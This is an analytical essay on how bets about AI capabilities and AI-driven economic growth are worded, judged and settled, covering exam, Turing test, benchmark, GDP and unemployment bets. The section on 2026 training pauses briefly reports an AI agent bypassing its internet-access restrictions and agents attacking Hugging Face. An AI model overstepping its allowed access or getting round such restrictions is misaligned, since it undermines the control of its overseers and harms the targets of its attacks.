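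Two good exam results in 2023 did not decide the bet. An AI with an 80% chance of an A on each exam has only about a 66% chance of getting at least five As out of six, assuming the results are independent. But models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and in February 2025 Manifold traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. He does not appear to have conceded. The terms require the test "by" January 2029 but don't specify whether Barnett can demand it earlier, so the bet may not be officially settled until six years after the answer was fairly clear.

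The bet's obvious weakness is that Caplan both writes and grades the exams. One of his readers noticed that he could win by filling an exam with questions that AI is known to answer badly. Tabarrok might not stop this, since a hard exam isn't necessarily a flawed one. Caplan gives no sign of planning this, and he promptly reported news that hurt his side of the bet. Still, the bettors could have removed the suspicion by having an assistant type up the AI's answers and mix them with the students' before Caplan graded them.

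Caplan could also lose this bet and still believe that AI will disappoint. Another reader objected that passing exams has no economic value and proposed testing whether AI could write marketing copy or film scripts. Professors set exams to measure students, who usually need some understanding to answer the questions, but an AI may answer them without being able to do an economist's job.

The Turing test is broader. Judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine, and the machine passes if they can't reliably tell which is which. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for optimistic forecasts, bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the bet, which the Long Now Foundation administers through its Long Bets registry. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with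 Mitchell Kapor?*, a session has at least three trials, each with interviews followed by a judges' vote, and a committee has some discretion over how to run the session.

Detailed rules like these protect the bettors from weak claims. In 2014 the makers of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) explains that this was not the test in the bet. Kurzweil rejected the claim even though he would have gained from it, and he expected many more dubious claims before a real pass.

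The same strictness could make a capable AI fail. Traders commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* discussed an AI that judges could identify because it was obviously cleverer than a person. One argued that it should fail, because Kapor had stressed how hard it would be to imitate a human precisely. He saw the bias against the machine as deliberate, since it leaves no room for doubt if the machine passes.

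That makes a pass strong evidence and a failure weak evidence. Kurzweil wins only if someone builds an AI that hides its speed and knowledge, and a committee organizes the sessions before the deadline. Companies have little commercial reason to build such an AI. Forecasters still favored him in 2025. Manifold's traders gave him 60% in July, and the forecasting question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in October.

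Marcus and Brundage tried to cover general ability with a list of ten tasks. They say that four are within reach of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new movie, two need an expert, and four would stretch the best people in the world. The last four include writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must do at least one of these three.

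A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide the bet. They will count a task if AI could have done it by the end of 2027 with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody tried. Without this rule, Brundage could lose because no company saw a profit in a task. But nobody is likely to spend $1 million on computing to decide where $22,000 in donations goes, so the judges may have to estimate the result of an experiment that was never run.

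The bettors have made one task more specific. Originally, AI had to convert "arbitrary" mathematical proofs into a form that software can check, so Marcus could have pointed to any single failure. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they specified 20 papers from different areas, all of which AI must convert correctly. The new version is easier to judge but still hard to pass, because a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time.

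"Pulitzer-caliber" needs the same treatment. The judges could give critics a mixture of AI-written books and recent Pulitzer finalists, with the authors' names removed, and count the task as completed if the critics rank some of the AI's books among the finalists. No such procedure exists for a Nobel-caliber discovery, whose importance may take decades to become clear. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast is nearly two years old, and the deadline is still more than a year away.

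### When the benchmark is faulty

A benchmark is a standard set of problems with an agreed way of scoring. Bettors can write "above 90% on benchmark X by 2027" and look up the score, but they may still need a judge. Problems with three benchmarks in 2026 would have caused disputes over a bet worded this way.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for the model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The outcome of a bet with a 90% threshold would therefore have depended on which harness counted.

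Both scores are accurate. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, and that figure also suits a bettor who wants to know how much the model can do without special help. The 99.9% figure better suits someone who wants to know what a complete AI product can do. The bettors could have settled which score counts by writing either "with the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models" or "with any harness whose score ARC Prize publishes" into the bet. If they couldn't agree on the wording, they would have seen that they were betting on different things.

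FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, which published a corrected version in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the update, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Such errors can change the outcome of a bet. If 15% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 85% and miss a bet's 90% threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

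A bet that names only "FrontierMath Tier 4" lets each side choose the version that suits it. Using the original version would keep its errors, but accepting any later version would let the maintainer change the difficulty. A workable clause would use the latest version published before the deadline, provided that the maintainer has only repaired or removed problems. If the maintainer has added problems, the bettors would count only the score on the original problems that remain.

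SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix faults in real software, using automatic tests to check the result. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

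Those percentages imply about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If the tests rejected every correct solution to those problems, an excellent programmer could score no higher than about 84%. A model that had memorized the expected solutions during training might score higher, so it might reach the bet's 90% threshold through memory rather than skill. The 2022 APPS milestone had the opposite fault, because its tests could accept incorrect programs.

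If a test might reject working solutions, the bettors could let either side send a sample of the rejected ones to an independent programmer, who would count those that work. They would also need to restrict the test to problems written after the model finished training, because a reviewer can't tell whether the model memorized a correct solution. These steps make the bet slower and more expensive to settle, which is reasonable for a $200,000 stake but not for a $500 one.

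### Leaving the decision to a third party

Bettors who can't foresee every defect can leave the decision to someone else. The analyst Samo Burja had said on a podcast that AGI was perhaps 20 to 50 years away. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger, who had taken the 2030 version of the benchmark bet, offered him $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. The bet would be settled by a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. One reader complained that the post didn't set out the criteria, so a stranger would have to follow the link to find them.

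A forecasting site has advantages over a friend of one of the bettors as a judge, because its staff have no stake in the bet and its rules are public. But a reader of Grilo's 2025 offer, which also depended on a Metaculus question, pointed out that this arrangement favors the skeptic. To win, the short-timelines side needs AI to arrive and the site to announce it on time. The site might close, perhaps because of gambling laws, or its staff might remove the question or tighten its wording. The reader also imagined a superintelligent AI that exists in 2027 but that people don't recognize until 2030, after the skeptic has collected.

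Suppose the site has a 97% chance of surviving, a 95% chance of keeping the wording and, if AGI arrives, an 85% chance of recognizing it by the deadline. Even if Helm-Burger were certain that AGI would arrive in time, his chance of winning would be the product of these, about 78%. He needs 91% to break even at his stakes, so he would expect to lose money.

Grilo replied that a change of wording wouldn't obviously favor either side, and offered to cancel the bet if the wording changed, unless both parties agreed to continue. That is a fair answer on wording, but the skeptic still benefits if the site closes or if AGI is recognized only after the deadline, so the bet needs a separate clause for each case. The bettors could name an arbiter to take over if the site closes, as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* does in case its data source disappears. They could also allow a year or two after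 the deadline for a ruling that AGI had arrived before it.

Even if a betting site stays in business, it may interpret a question more literally than bettors expect. 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that people bet on Time choosing "AI," with more than $6 million at stake on Polymarket alone. Time chose the "Architects of AI," the people who build it. Polymarket and Kalshi ruled that the architects were not AI, so these bettors lost.

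A registry such as Long Bets can hold the stakes and judge the result. In 2017, *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* found no complaints about the roughly nine bets that had finished, but it warned that the registry could still collapse or make a plainly wrong decision. The service costs $50 per prediction and half the growth of the invested stakes.

Individual judges are cheaper but can lose interest. When Alexander asked Chen to confirm his grading of the Imagen 3 pictures, Chen didn't answer. Alexander found that Chen was probably a billionaire because his company had done so well. Alexander could wait for a reply because he and Vitor had named Gwern as the final judge. A bet with a longer deadline should name at least one replacement judge.

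### If the laboratories slow down

Most capability bets have no rule for what happens if AI companies deliberately hold back. In 2022, a reader who wanted to take the short-timelines side of Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet proposed voiding it if there was evidence of "a deliberate or coordinated slowdown" by the major laboratories. He didn't expect a slowdown, but he didn't want a bet that would lose him money if one happened, because it would give him a reason to hope that the companies kept going.

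It soon became unclear what would trigger the clause. In March 2023, readers learned that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 the previous August and spent months testing it. One asked whether this counted as a deliberate slowdown by a major laboratory, and whether the clause required more than one laboratory to slow down. The reader who had proposed the clause wasn't sure. OpenAI seemed to have developed the model as fast as it could and then waited before releasing it.

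The pauses of 2026 would have made the dispute unavoidable. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

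All of these were deliberate, so the August pause alone would probably have voided an eight-year bet under the 2022 wording. A clause that said "deliberate and coordinated" probably would not have applied, because the two companies acted separately, each in response to its own incidents. Their chief executives publicly agreed that the industry should control its pace, but their shared commitment was to admit outside evaluators.

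Voiding a bet over a two-week pause would be absurd, and it would help whoever was losing. By August 2026, the long-timelines side of the benchmark bet had very probably already lost because of the olympiad and MATH results, and it could have used the pause clause to get its money back. That would have been especially unfair because OpenAI paused after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and an AI capable of such an attack is evidence for short timelines.

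Such a clause also changes the question. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a major slowdown, which would cut the chance of AGI to 10%. Her credence without a slowdown must then be 50% (0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.40). If she bet on AGI by 2030 at even stakes, she would expect to lose money on an ordinary bet but break even on one that a slowdown would void. The clause suits people who disagree about how hard AGI is to build, but not those who disagree about when it will arrive, with politics and caution included.

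Bettors who want a clause about pauses in AI development could extend the deadline by the length of the pause instead of voiding the bet. They could require at least two named companies to announce that they have stopped training new frontier models for six months or more, and state that a delay between training and release doesn't count. None of the pauses announced by early October 2026 had lasted that long. A company could still slow down without telling anyone, and neither bettor could prove it.

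## How are bets on AI's economic effects written?

An AI system could pass all of these tests and leave most people's jobs and incomes much as they were. Bettors can instead bet directly on jobs and incomes, using figures that governments already publish. In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered a bet of this kind, that AI would not disrupt the US economy within three years. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explained that economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable," whereas nobody has scientifically defined AGI or the Singularity, so people can keep changing what counts as either.

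Official figures are also harder to manipulate than benchmark scores. A company can raise its model's score by training it on the benchmark's questions, but it has no similar way to raise GDP, and the government statisticians who calculate GDP have no stake in the bet.

Official economic figures come out late. The US government first estimates a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, and it usually publishes a year's household incomes the following September. Businesses also need time to adopt a new technology, so AI might be able to do most office work for years before GDP or unemployment reflects it. Agencies also revise their figures after publishing them, so a bet has to specify which version counts. For example, Good Judgment Open's *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate*, a forecasting question with a threshold of 4.8%, counts the first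 revision to a month's figure but not the second.

GDP also leaves out much of what people don't pay for. If a patient stops paying a doctor $200 for advice and gets equally good advice from a free AI system, the visit drops out of GDP and the free advice isn't counted. (In Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses what real GDP misses.) A bettor who expects AI to make many services almost free could be right and still lose a bet on GDP growth.

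A statistic can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Manifold's *When will the US unemployment rate (U3 or U6) increase* therefore counts a rise of three points only if a credible poll finds that economists consider AI a major contributor. This requirement brings back the kind of judgment that bettors chose statistics to avoid, and it depends on someone running the poll.

### How much growth is enough?

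Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ so much that bettors can choose from a wide range of thresholds. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, with people who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. Growth above 30% a year is the usual definition of "explosive growth," and the one used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes such growth as ten times faster than is typical in today's richest economies.

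In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater gave explosive growth a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people do. His opponent gave it 10% to 20%. A bet can't use these figures directly, because they assume that the automation happens and give no date for it. Suppose both gave such automation a 50% chance of happening in time for the bet's deadline, and thought explosive growth was impossible without it. Their credences in explosive growth by the deadline would be about 33% and 5% to 10%, so both should want a bet with a break-even probability of 20%.

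As it happens, three of the bets below use exactly that figure.

| Bettors, with the side expecting disruption first | What that side needs | Stakes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Ted Sanders, 2023 | World output or energy use 30% above its previous yearly peak by January 1, 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett and Caplan, 2023 | World output 30% above its previous yearly peak by January 1, 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | 20% |
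| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output at least four times or at most half its 2024 level in some year up to 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| David Manheim and Grilo, 2025 | US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027 | $1,000 against $2,000 | 33% |
| MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen against Moll and Ho, 2026 | US output per person 15% above its earlier peak by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |

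### The 2026 growth bet, clause by clause

In a post on X on August 14, 2026, Moll proposed the largest of these bets, and the parties agreed on terms within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records the terms.

The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in some quarter is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier. At 2% a year, roughly the average for the twentieth century, output per person takes about seven years to rise by 15%, so that side needs about seven years of ordinary growth in one. The 15% threshold is half the usual one for explosive growth, but Moll would still win if growth jumped to 10% a year and stayed there for seven years, which would almost double output per person.

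The deadline is also effectively earlier than stated. To qualify in the last quarter of 2033, output has to be 15% above a peak reached by the last quarter of 2032, so a boom that begins in the middle of 2033 would have to produce the whole 15% in about half a year.

The parties named the exact data series, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes every quarter, so neither side can later choose whichever measure of growth favors it. The series adjusts for inflation and measures output per person, so nobody can win just because prices jump or immigration raises the population.

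On August 15, Moll posted the rule about previous peaks to exclude rebounds from recessions. Suppose output falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and is back at 100 a year later. It has grown by 17.6% in that year, but under the rule its growth is zero because it has only returned to its previous peak.

The rule could hurt the fast-growth side if AI first disrupts the economy and then makes it boom. If output drops from 100 to 90 and then rises by 25% in a year, it reaches 112.5, which isn't enough to win. But if growth continues at that pace for one more quarter, output reaches about 119 while the relevant peak is still 100, and the fast-growth side wins. The rule therefore makes that side lose only if the boom is brief or comes right at the deadline.

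MacAskill posted the clause that protects his own side, which counts only humans as people. If official statistics began including AI systems in the population, and there were as many of them as there are Americans, output per person would halve. The clause can hurt Moll only if the statistics start counting AI systems.

The terms have no equivalent rule for a fall in the human population. If a catastrophe killed 15% of Americans and automated factories kept total output steady, output per person would rise by 17.6%, and Moll and Ho would have to pay. Probably neither side wanted that outcome to count as fast growth.

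The bet settles as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, so the losers can't wait until 2034 hoping for a downward revision. If none does, Moll's side wins when BEA first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033, which the parties expect in early 2034. If a release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will use BEA's third estimate for that quarter instead, so that a close result doesn't depend on an early estimate. Revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet.

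This protects the parties from small revisions but not from large ones. A first estimate of 15.6% would settle the bet immediately, even if BEA lowered it to 14.8% two months later. A wider band, perhaps from 14% to 16%, would have made such a mistake less likely but would have required a short wait.

If BEA abandons the series or the result is unclear, a neutral arbiter will decide. The parties have put off choosing one. Agreeing on a name would have been easier in August 2026 than it will be during a dispute over up to $240,000, when each side will have a reason to reject anyone who seems to favor the other.

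The bet is three separate contracts, although people describe it as one. MacAskill bets $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. Nobody has to cover an ally's debt, and Moll would still owe MacAskill if Ho couldn't pay. All the sums rise with US consumer prices from August 2026, so inflation won't reduce the real value of the payout.

Four of the five bettors would take their winnings in cash. If MacAskill wins, Moll will instead give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety, AI governance or other threats to humanity's survival. This partly solves the problem that a dollar may be worth less to a winner in a boom, if such charities can still use the money then.

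Nobody has put money in escrow. This avoids locking up $300,000 for more than seven years, but whoever wins must rely on the loser's reputation to get paid. The risk is greatest for Albanie and Cohen, since Ho has promised them a combined $200,000. A boom in output per person would probably make Ho richer too, unless his savings were in the kinds of business that AI ruined.

None of the clauses requires AI to have caused the growth. This matters less than it would in a bet with a lower threshold, because hardly anything else makes a rich economy grow by 15% in a year. But US output grew by 18.9% in 1942 as the country mobilized for world war, and another mobilization on that scale could win the bet for people who were wrong about AI.

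### When one of the bettors is the judge

Karnofsky and Caplan avoided most of this drafting by letting Caplan judge the outcome. He will ask whether it is plausible that world output has at least quadrupled or halved since 2024, and he will judge this "conceptually, as opposed to officially," so he can overrule the published figures.

Output that quadruples in 20 years grows by an average of 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) ≈ 1.072). At 3% a year, it would grow only by a factor of 1.8. If growth stays at 3% until 2034, it must average about 11.5% over the remaining ten years for output to quadruple. If it stays at 3% until 2039, it must average about 21% over the remaining five. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

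Karnofsky's bet is on how large the economy becomes, whereas Moll's is on how fast it grows. If world output grew 10% a year, it would be 6.7 times larger in 20 years and Karnofsky would easily win, but the same rate in the United States would never trigger Moll's bet. One year of 15% growth and 19 years of 3% would trigger a bet like Moll's but only double output, well short of what Karnofsky needs to win.

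Caplan's discretion mainly helps Karnofsky. They wanted the bet to cover futures in which official statistics go badly wrong. Karnofsky's example is AI systems that produce enormous quantities of things for their own mysterious purposes, without enriching or attacking anybody. Perhaps no country would count this as its output, but Caplan has promised to try to count it. The word "plausible" also helps Karnofsky, since he doesn't have to prove that the economy reached the target. If a catastrophe halved world output, there might be no reliable statistics at all, but a person could still see what had happened.

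One objection to the bet is that Caplan himself would decide whether he pays $5,000 or collects $1,000. He admits that the terms make him "the judge in my own case" and says he will try to deserve the trust.

Karnofsky doesn't need to trust Caplan completely, because he breaks even with a 17% chance of being paid. If he thinks his side has a 25% chance of being right, Caplan would have to concede in only two-thirds of the cases in which he should (0.25 × 2/3 ≈ 17%). Caplan also has a public reputation as a bettor, which is probably worth more to him than $6,000. Honest disagreement is a harder problem, because someone who has argued for decades that AI is like electricity may sincerely doubt that a swarm of machines building things in space counts as production.

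If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, nobody has to pay, but a backup judge will still name a winner. Caplan chose the three backups, Alex Tabarrok, Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma, in that order.

A fixed statistical series seems better for a seven-year bet with $300,000 at stake, because the series will probably still exist and people are more tempted to dispute the result when the sum is large. Judgment makes more sense for a 20-year bet on an event that might make the statistics unreliable. Karnofsky could have had the same flexibility without the conflict of interest if Tabarrok had been the judge from the start instead of the first substitute.

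### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

DeBoer offered the bet to Scott Alexander, whom he described as an "AI enthusiast." According to the text a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, the bet was for $5,000, presumably at even stakes, and would be settled on February 14, 2029. DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions for a "normal" economy held on that date.

The list below shows the conditions from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* and the probability traders gave that each would hold. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1.

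| Condition | Chance of holding |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labor force | 87% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
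| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by at most 35% | 87% |
| Employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by at most 45% | 85% |
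| Real median pay in computer and mathematical jobs has fallen by at most 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school education | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

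Most of these are around 90%, but deBoer needs all 17 conditions to hold. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be 0.9^17, or about 17%. Multiplying the actual prices instead gives 8%.

Traders on a separate market, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, gave the whole set of conditions a 61% chance. The two markets' estimates are consistent only if the conditions tend to hold or fail together. That is plausible, because an upheaval that put a third of office workers out of a job would also affect wages, profits and inequality. One commenter on the first market pointed out that the 17% figure is wrong for this reason.

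The prices also suggest that traders saw the conditions as tightly linked. All the conditions together can't be more likely to hold than the least likely one, which stood at 71%, so 61% is close to the maximum. The chances of failure in the table add up to 2.3, so traders expected 2.3 conditions to fail on average. If there is a 39% chance that any fail, then about six must fail on average in the futures where deBoer loses (2.3 / 0.39 ≈ 5.9). Traders were therefore mostly imagining either a normal economy or a thoroughly abnormal one, with little in between.

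These prices may be unreliable, because the bets use play money and the market on individual conditions had only 66 traders. A price of 89% implies an 11% chance that more than 18% of American workers will be unemployed in early 2029. One trader thought hardly any of the conditions had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Traders may not have bothered to tie up play money for three years to correct a price from 89% to 99%. If so, the conditions are less closely linked than the arithmetic suggests.

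Nearly everyone who studied the list objected to the condition about occupational categories. DeBoer didn't specify how broad a category had to be, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes figures for about two dozen major groups and for some 800 detailed occupations. If each occupation had a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance that at least one of 800 would do so is about 55%. With 23 major groups, the chance is only about 2%. A commenter suggested that interpreters and translators, a small occupation that AI already threatens, were the most likely to violate the condition. Kling thought deBoer was rash to include it, and zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, took deBoer's side on every condition except that one. A minimum category size, such as a million jobs, would have fixed the problem.

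The bet settles on February 14, 2029, when the latest official figures on household income and inequality will probably describe 2027. If AI transformed the labor market during 2028, the unemployment and GDP figures could reflect it, but the Gini coefficient and median household income would still describe the economy before the change. DeBoer could have avoided this by asking for the first figures that cover early 2029 and waiting another year or so to settle.

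### Were the thresholds too lax?

Most criticism of the offer was that deBoer had made it too easy for himself to win. He could win with unemployment at 17%, GDP down by 29% and shares down by 59%, even though that would not be a normal economy. He could also win after three years in which GDP grew by 10% a year, several times its usual rate. One Manifold commenter called the wager self-defeating, because deBoer would win if the economy stayed just inside the limits, even though that result would support Alexander's view of AI. The same commenter noted that Alexander could also win too easily, because it would be enough for one small occupation to shrink.

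A comment under Kling's post, evidently by deBoer, gives two reasons for setting the unemployment limit at 18%. AI enthusiasts had said that AI was about to put huge numbers of people out of work, and the limit reflected that claim. The pandemic had also pushed unemployment to about 15% only a few years earlier, so with a lower limit he could have lost because of a disaster unrelated to AI. He had found it difficult to set thresholds that avoided this.

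The first answer works well against some predictions. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as expecting AI to fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. On that schedule, the automation would have happened by August 2027, and employers would have had another year and a half to dismiss people before the bet ended. DeBoer also cited a claim, which he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. Anyone who believed either prediction should have expected several of the bet's conditions to fail.

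The criticism that the terms are too lax also applies less to the list as a whole than to its weakest items. DeBoer loses if productivity grows by more than 8% in one year, which is a little over half the growth rate that MacAskill needs. The three-year limit of 20% on productivity growth works out to 6.3% a year. This limit would usually be broken before the 35% limit on GDP growth, because GDP could grow that much in three years without breaking it only if Americans also worked about 12% more hours.

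But the thresholds did not match what Alexander believed. Precariat Musings quotes him as answering that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years to appear. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

Alexander later set out his views more fully in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap" between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs is under three years, and a 50% chance that it is under ten. For AI to be doing half of knowledge work by February 2029, AGI would have to both arrive and spread quickly. If his chance of AGI by then is about 30%, and the diffusion gap is independent of when AGI arrives, the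 combined chance is less than 8%.

A smaller disruption, a war, or a financial crisis could break one of deBoer's conditions, so Alexander's chance of winning was better than 8%, though probably still below the 50% he needed. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, leaving out the condition on occupations, and Manifold's traders gave him about the same chance with that condition included. Kling still rejected deBoer's skepticism, because he expected many or all of the conditions to fail within six or eight years.

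DeBoer objected to the counter-offer as a retreat under pressure from an extravagant claim to a safer one, according to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The complaint would be fair if Alexander had predicted mass unemployment by 2029. Alexander had put his name to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives very quickly, which explains why deBoer expected him to defend an early date. But in his answer, Alexander named the period when he did expect the effects and offered to bet on it.

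DeBoer had a stronger reason to refuse "the same bet for 2036," which is that the same thresholds mean something quite different over ten years. GDP that grows by 3% a year is 34% larger after ten years, almost at the limit. The limit of 20% on total productivity growth would be even worse for him if it covered the whole period, since growth of only 1.9% a year would break it. The TBPN interview puts recent productivity growth at 2.7% in 2025 and an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, so a slightly better decade than the last one could have cost deBoer the bet without any help from AI. A fair ten-year version would need limits on average yearly growth in place of totals. No such version has appeared, and the two men do not seem to have made a bet. (What an offer like this proves when nobody takes it is a separate matter.)

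### Unemployment in 2027

A bet on a single statistic is easier to understand than a bet on 17, but the question of what caused a change matters more. In May 2025 Grilo bet David Manheim, who has a strong record in forecasting tournaments, about US unemployment. Under the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organization of Manheim's choice if the monthly unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. Grilo needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even, and Manheim needs one-third.

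Using the average for the year prevents a brief spike from deciding the bet, but a recession still could. Average US unemployment was above 8% in every year from 2009 to 2012 and again in 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Manheim was partly betting on a recession. He said he had shorter timelines than Grilo, and he was pessimistic about US economic policy under Trump. He thought AI companies were holding up an otherwise stalled economy. If they did well, AI would probably displace workers, and if they failed, the stock market would crash. Either could raise unemployment and win him the bet, so a win would be weak evidence about AI timelines.

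Other forum members thought Manheim had accepted poor odds. Thomas Kwa argued that unemployment would exceed 8% only if AI replaced people faster than they could find other work, even during the boom that such AI would create, and that robots would not be good enough by 2027. Grilo offered Kwa the same two-to-one odds for 2029. Kwa declined, but thought the offer was a sign that Manheim should have received three to one or better for the earlier date. Manheim agreed that he would have liked better odds, though he considered the bet close to fair. He said he had made it mostly to put his unusually pessimistic views on record. It was also a hedge, because he would need the money more in a recession.

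Dan Keys, another commenter, disagreed with this reasoning because he thought the benefits of public betting depended on people making bets they expected to be very profitable. Accepting neutral odds just to make a bet happen, in his view, weakens the signal. The terms of this bet show only that Manheim's credence was near one-third and that Grilo's was below that. Observers would have learned more about both estimates if Manheim had held out for odds midway between them.

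A reader also asked what would happen if there were no reliable data by 2027. Grilo replied that the bet would follow whatever figure appeared in the Federal Reserve's database, reliable or not, and that the two bettors had not discussed what to do if none appeared. Three weeks later Manheim suggested that if the government stopped collecting the data for political reasons, they should choose an arbiter or cancel the bet. Grilo was open to doing this after any significant change in the rate's definition or reliability, but only if they both agreed that such a change had occurred. That leaves the problem largely unsolved, because whoever benefited from a bad number would have a reason to defend it.

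Grilo also suggested betting $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000 that world energy consumption would not grow by more than 25% in any year before 2035. Kwa had put the chance of such growth above 25%, the break-even probability, so he expected the bet to be profitable on average. He still declined, partly because he expected financial markets to offer better odds on such an unlikely event.

### Explosive growth, and a crash

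Under his 2023 bet with Ted Sanders, Barnett wins if either real gross world product or world energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by January 1, 2043. Measurements of energy use don't depend on prices or on how statisticians value free services, so they could reveal an industrial boom that GDP missed. But they could miss a boom in which AI made the economy more efficient, which is a good reason to accept either measure.

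Barnett's second bet, with Caplan, drops the energy condition and halves the stakes. They agreed to pay in shares, so the loser will owe whatever an S&P 500 investment made in July 2023 is worth by then. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. The bet is off if either of them dies before it is settled. The terms Caplan published, unlike Moll and MacAskill's, name no data source, so he and Barnett may have to choose among competing estimates of world output.

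Barnett argues that companies can copy AI workers far faster than people can raise children, and that the growing workforce would also improve the technology. Caplan expects resource shortages, distribution problems and above all politics to get in the way, because getting the right building permits can take a decade. The bet's terms require world output to exceed 130% of its previous peak, which is growth of 30%. Caplan appears to have read this as growth of 130%, since he asks how output is supposed to "more than double in a year." His argument about permits also applies to growth of 30%, but it is considerably weaker against that figure.

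Forecasters with very short timelines have also taken growth bets. One of deBoer's readers reported betting the AI Futures team, the group behind *AI 2027*, that US real GDP growth would not average more than 20% a year over any five-year period. The bet is due to be settled in 2030. The reader arrived at 20% by multiplying the highest five-year average on record, 13.3% in the period ending in 1943, by one and a half.

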